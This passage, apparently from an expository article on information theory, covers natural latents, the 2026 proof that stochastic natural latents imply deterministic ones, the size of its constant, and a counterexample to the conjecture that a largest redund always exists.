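Both are at most 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med). If the original errors all equal ε, the sharper bounds give 9ε, the same factor as in the failed theorem. Redrawing from X2 works the same way, with the two redundancy errors exchanged.

JS divergence never exceeds 1 bit, so a rare event can't add 21 bits times its probability to the error. In the two-bit example, redrawing Λ from X2 raises the redundancy error by a factor of only about 1.8, however rare the mismatch is. Lorell's numerical tests found no violation. A reader had Claude write a search for counterexamples, which found none. As a control, the reader had Claude run similar searches on the August theorem, and these reported counterexamples.

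Lorell's theorem repairs the resampling step by measuring error with JS divergence instead of KL divergence, but it does not produce a deterministic natural latent. The merging argument was written for KL divergence and has a separate gap. The new bounds cannot be converted into KL bounds, because a small JS divergence is compatible with an arbitrarily large KL divergence. The simple bound is also uninformative once the original errors add up to 0.2 bits, because it is five times their sum and JS divergence cannot exceed 1 bit.

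Lorell was unsure whether to switch the whole theory to JS divergence. One commenter defended KL divergence because it measures how much using the wrong distribution worsens the compression or prediction of data, which gives minds a reason to prefer models that keep it low. The uniqueness theorem is stated in terms of entropy and mutual information, so switching would have required a new version of it too.

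## The 2026 theorem and the size of its constant

After finding the error in the August 2025 proof, Gillen and Harwood tried and failed to prove the conjecture themselves. In January 2026 they published numerical evidence for it. For a given pair of observables, they added up the three errors of the best stochastic natural latent and compared the total with that of the best deterministic one.

### Latents that always exist

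Some deterministic natural latents exist for any X1 and X2, although their errors may be large. One is the constant latent, whose only error is a mediation error of I(X1;X2). A copy latent equals one of the observables. A copy of X1 is an exact mediator that X1 fixes, so its only error is the H(X1|X2) bits of uncertainty that X2 leaves about it. Copying X2 instead costs H(X2|X1). The best of these three latents therefore has a total error of

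min[I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)]

For two fair bits, H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1) both equal 1 − I(X1;X2), so this minimum is never more than 0.5 bits. It reaches 0.5 when the bits disagree about 11 percent of the time.

No other function of two such bits does better. The four possible pairs form a ring (00, 01, 11, 10) in which neighbours share a value of X1 or of X2. If a function gives two neighbours different values, the shared bit alone doesn't determine the function's value, and this adds ½H(X1|X2) to the redundancy errors. A function that isn't constant must change at least twice around the ring, so its redundancy errors total at least H(X1|X2), the same as for a copy.

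Latents with some randomness can do better. These are the errors, in bits, when the bits disagree 11 percent of the time:

| Latent | Mediation error | Stochastic redundancy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 |
| Copy of X1 | 0 | 0 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hidden bit behind both | 0 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Best latent found | 0.07 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.275 |

The hidden bit comes from a construction in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), which treats X1 and X2 as separate noisy copies of a third bit. Here each copy is wrong 5.8 percent of the time. No exact mediator has a lower total than this bit. According to a lemma in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014), the smallest total for an exact mediator is the least information that such a mediator can carry about the observables,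 minus I(X1;X2). Here that is 0.86 − 0.50 bits.

Gillen and Harwood found that allowing a little mediation error lowers the total error further. Their best latent equals the shared value about 95 percent of the time when the bits agree, and is a fair coin flip when they disagree. This latent's total error is 0.275 bits, so the best deterministic latent has about 1.82 times as much error. This was the largest ratio they found for binary variables.

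For fair bits, they came close to a proof. They solved exactly for the best latent of this form and showed that no small change improves it, but they did not rule out a better latent of a very different kind. When the bits disagree more than a quarter of the time, no small change improves on the constant latent either, and randomness no longer seems to help.

They also searched for bad cases among variables with three values, where the worst ratios clustered around 1.79. A few ratios came out higher, but only because the optimizer got stuck before finding the best latent. That problem gets much worse as the number of values grows, so the searches are weaker evidence about variables with many values.

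### Two routes that did not lead to a proof

Gillen and Harwood hoped to show that the total error of a stochastic natural latent is always at least some fixed fraction of min[I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)]. One of the three latents that always exist would then be good enough in every case, which would prove the conjecture.

A comment on their post rules this out with an example. Let X1 and X2 be random strings of 2k bits whose first k bits are identical and whose other bits are independent. The shared half is an exact deterministic natural latent. But the constant has an error of k bits because the observables share k bits, and a copy of either observable has an error of k bits because each leaves k bits of uncertainty about the other. A general proof therefore needs a latent that isolates the shared part of the observables, which none of these three does.

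*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes a different approach. For a latent Γ that is a function of the observables, the three deterministic errors add up to

I(X1;X2) + 3H(Γ) − 2[I(X1;Γ) + I(X2;Γ)]

At a given entropy, the best function is therefore the one that shares the most information with the two observables separately. The post shows that the conjecture would follow if some function always matched the stochastic latent's information about X1, about X2 and about the pair. Such a function would have the same mediation error as the stochastic latent, and its deterministic redundancy errors would equal the stochastic ones. No such function exists in general, because for the fair bits the best function has a total error of 0.50 bits and the best stochastic latent has 0.275. A proof along these lines would have to show that some function comes close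 enough to matching the stochastic latent.

### Lorell's theorem

Gillen and Harwood suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the conjecture "in the next year or two". It took about seven months. On 11 August 2026, Lorell published a proof of the following theorem. There is a constant C such that, for any X1 and X2 with finitely many values, some function Γ of the pair satisfies

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)]

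for every latent Λ. The proof gives C = 1771.

The constant does not depend on how many values the observables can take. Γ is an exact function of the observables, and the same Γ works for every Λ. One can choose it without using Λ, by taking the function with the smallest total error.

Together with the uniqueness theorem, this result extends the guarantee about translation to agents who start with stochastic latents. If Alice's latent has a total error of s, there is a deterministic natural latent Γ with a total error of at most Cs, and any mediator that Bob uses determines Γ to within Cs plus the mediator's own error. Alice's latent is also approximately a mediator, so it nearly determines Γ, which is therefore close to a coarse-graining of her latent. The theorem does not guarantee that Bob can recover the rest of her latent, such as the low-order digits of a coin's bias.

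Lorell spent about a month getting language models to write the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check step by step. Another researcher had spent about three weeks trying to get a proof from Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The model found and repaired dozens of flaws in its own argument, and the researcher gave up because it was unclear how much of it was sound. Lean removes that doubt about a proof's steps, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant.

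One reader had written a formal version of the conjecture by hand before Lorell's post appeared, which allowed a good independent check. A short piece of connecting code derived that version from Lorell's result. The reader also ran the proof through a checker built to catch attempts to trick Lean.

Lorell did not write the argument out in prose, joking that it was "not suitable for even impolite human company". The proof also does not give a practical way to find Γ. In principle one could try every function, but two observables with ten values each have 100 possible pairs of values, and there are more than 10^115 ways to sort those pairs into groups. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell planned to compute the deterministic latent behind any stochastic natural latent they found in data. The new theorem guarantees that this latent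 exists, but they would still need a method for computing it.

### How large is C?

The constant of 1771 is much larger than Wentworth and Lorell had wanted. If each stochastic error is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so the theorem only guarantees that each deterministic error is at most 5,313ε. Wentworth and Lorell had offered a bounty for a bound of 2ε or 3ε, and the failed proof would have given 9ε.

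Others soon reduced the constant with the help of language models, first to 698 and then to 96. Lorell hopes to get it down to between 2 and 5, and to find a simpler proof.

Lorell's numerical tests had suggested a value of about 1.838, close to Gillen and Harwood's 1.82, but a reader then showed that C must be at least 1.948. So for some observables, the best function is nearly twice as bad as the best stochastic latent. The earlier searches missed these cases, so the true value may be higher than 1.948.

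Even with C = 96, the theorem's bound is too loose to be informative for most examples. For any two fair bits, either a constant or a copy of one of them is a deterministic natural latent with a total error of at most 0.5 bits. The theorem improves on this only if the total stochastic error is below 0.5/96, or about 0.005 bits. With C = 1771, the threshold was about 0.0003 bits.

For larger observables, the bound is lower than the constant latent's error only when the total stochastic error is below about 1 percent of the information that the observables share. The coin of unknown bias is far from meeting this condition. Two batches of 1,000 flips share 3.9 bits, and the bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic natural latent with an error of at most 96 bits. The constant latent has an error of 3.9 bits, and a latent that records which tenth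 of the range contains the bias has an error of about 1.6 bits.

The shared information grows by only half a bit each time the batches double in length, so batches of roughly 10^58 flips would be needed for it to exceed 96 bits. If C were 2, the bound would be useful at 1,000 flips.

Even with a large constant, the theorem shows that if the errors of the best stochastic natural latent shrink towards zero, those of the best deterministic one shrink at least in proportion, whether or not the observables become more complicated at the same time. The earlier numerical evidence could not settle this, because it came from variables with two or three values.

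### Why the theorem adds the errors together

One reader wanted a stronger result, in which Γ's mediation error is no larger than Λ's and its redundancy errors are at most a fixed multiple of Λ's. This would show that one can remove the randomness from a latent without making it a worse mediator. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, found a counterexample.

Let X1 be a fair bit and X2 a copy of it that is wrong with probability q. Write h(q) for the entropy of an event with probability q, which here equals H(X1|X2). Let Λ equal X1 with probability p and otherwise be blank, with independent randomness deciding which. Its errors are

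- mediation: (1 − p) I(X1;X2)
- redundancy: I(Λ;X1|X2) = p h(q) and I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0

The constant latent has a mediation error of I(X1;X2), which is slightly too high for any p above zero. By the ring argument, every other function of the two bits has redundancy errors of at least h(q). The smallest error of any function that meets the requirement is therefore 1/p times the error of Λ, and this ratio grows without limit as p approaches zero.

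For example, if q is 10 percent and p is 1 percent, Λ has a mediation error of 0.526 bits, compared with 0.531 for the constant. Λ's redundancy error is 0.0047 bits. To match this tiny improvement in mediation, a function of the bits must have a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, 100 times as much.

A random latent can mix a copy and a constant in any proportion, but a function must be one or the other. This causes trouble only because the mediation requirement is so strict. If Γ may have up to twice the mediation error of Λ, the constant qualifies whenever p is at most one half. For larger p, a copy has less than twice the error of Λ, so the ratio in this example never exceeds 2. Adding the errors also avoids the problem, since a small decrease in one error can offset a small increase in another.

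The sum in the theorem weights mediation and redundancy equally. If mediation counts w times as much, with w above 1, the theorem gives a bound with wC in place of C. A single constant that worked for every weight would be a stronger result, and this counterexample does not rule it out.

### More than two observables

Many natural latents, such as the temperature of a gas, involve more than two parts of the world. A reader, working mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, extended the theorem to any finite number of observables, again with a proof in Lean. In the extended theorem, the constant depends on the number of observables.

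With several observables, natural latents can differ in how redundant they are. A strong natural latent can be estimated from any single observable. A weak one may require all but one of the observables, though any one can be left out. The proof at first covered only weak natural latents, which its author had not intended. The finished version covers both kinds and everything in between.

### Is there always a largest redund?

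In *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (May 2025), Wentworth and Lorell offered a separate prize for a proof that any two observables have a largest redund, even if they have no good natural latent. A redund is a latent that satisfies stochastic redundancy to within ε. The largest one, Ω, would have to contain nearly everything that any other redund reveals about the observables, and the two observables together would have to nearly determine Ω. All the errors had to be small multiples of ε. A proof would also have settled the stochastic-to-deterministic conjecture, which is why the title mentions a second $500.

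Without errors the answer is yes, and Ω is the block label. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* gives a short proof that, among redunds that each observable determines exactly, the one with the most entropy determines all the others. If Z has the most entropy and Y is another redund, then Z and Y together are also a redund. The combination can't have more entropy than Z, so Z determines Y.

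This argument fails when redunds have errors, because combining them also combines their errors. In a reader's counterexample, X1 is a random string of n bits, and X2 is the same string, except that with probability ε the whole string is missing. Each bit of the string is a redund to within ε, since X1 determines it and X2 leaves ε bits of uncertainty about it. But Ω has to contain nearly all the information in each of the n bits.

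If Ω still records the string when it is missing from X2, then X2 leaves nε bits of uncertainty about Ω. If Ω is blank in that case, it reveals to someone who knows X1 whether the string is missing from X2, and the resulting error is about ε log₂(1/ε) bits. With 20 bits and a one-in-a-trillion chance of a missing string, the error is about 20ε if Ω keeps the string and about 41ε if it is blank. With long enough strings and small enough ε, both errors exceed any fixed multiple of ε, and compromises between the two choices do not avoid this.

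The conjecture about largest redunds is therefore false in the form the bounty asked for. This doesn't conflict with Lorell's theorem, because any natural latent over these observables also has a total error many times larger than ε. One commenter had earlier suggested judging a redund by the fraction of its information that is shared, instead of setting a fixed limit on the unshared amount. A redund that combined many smaller ones could then have a proportionally larger error.
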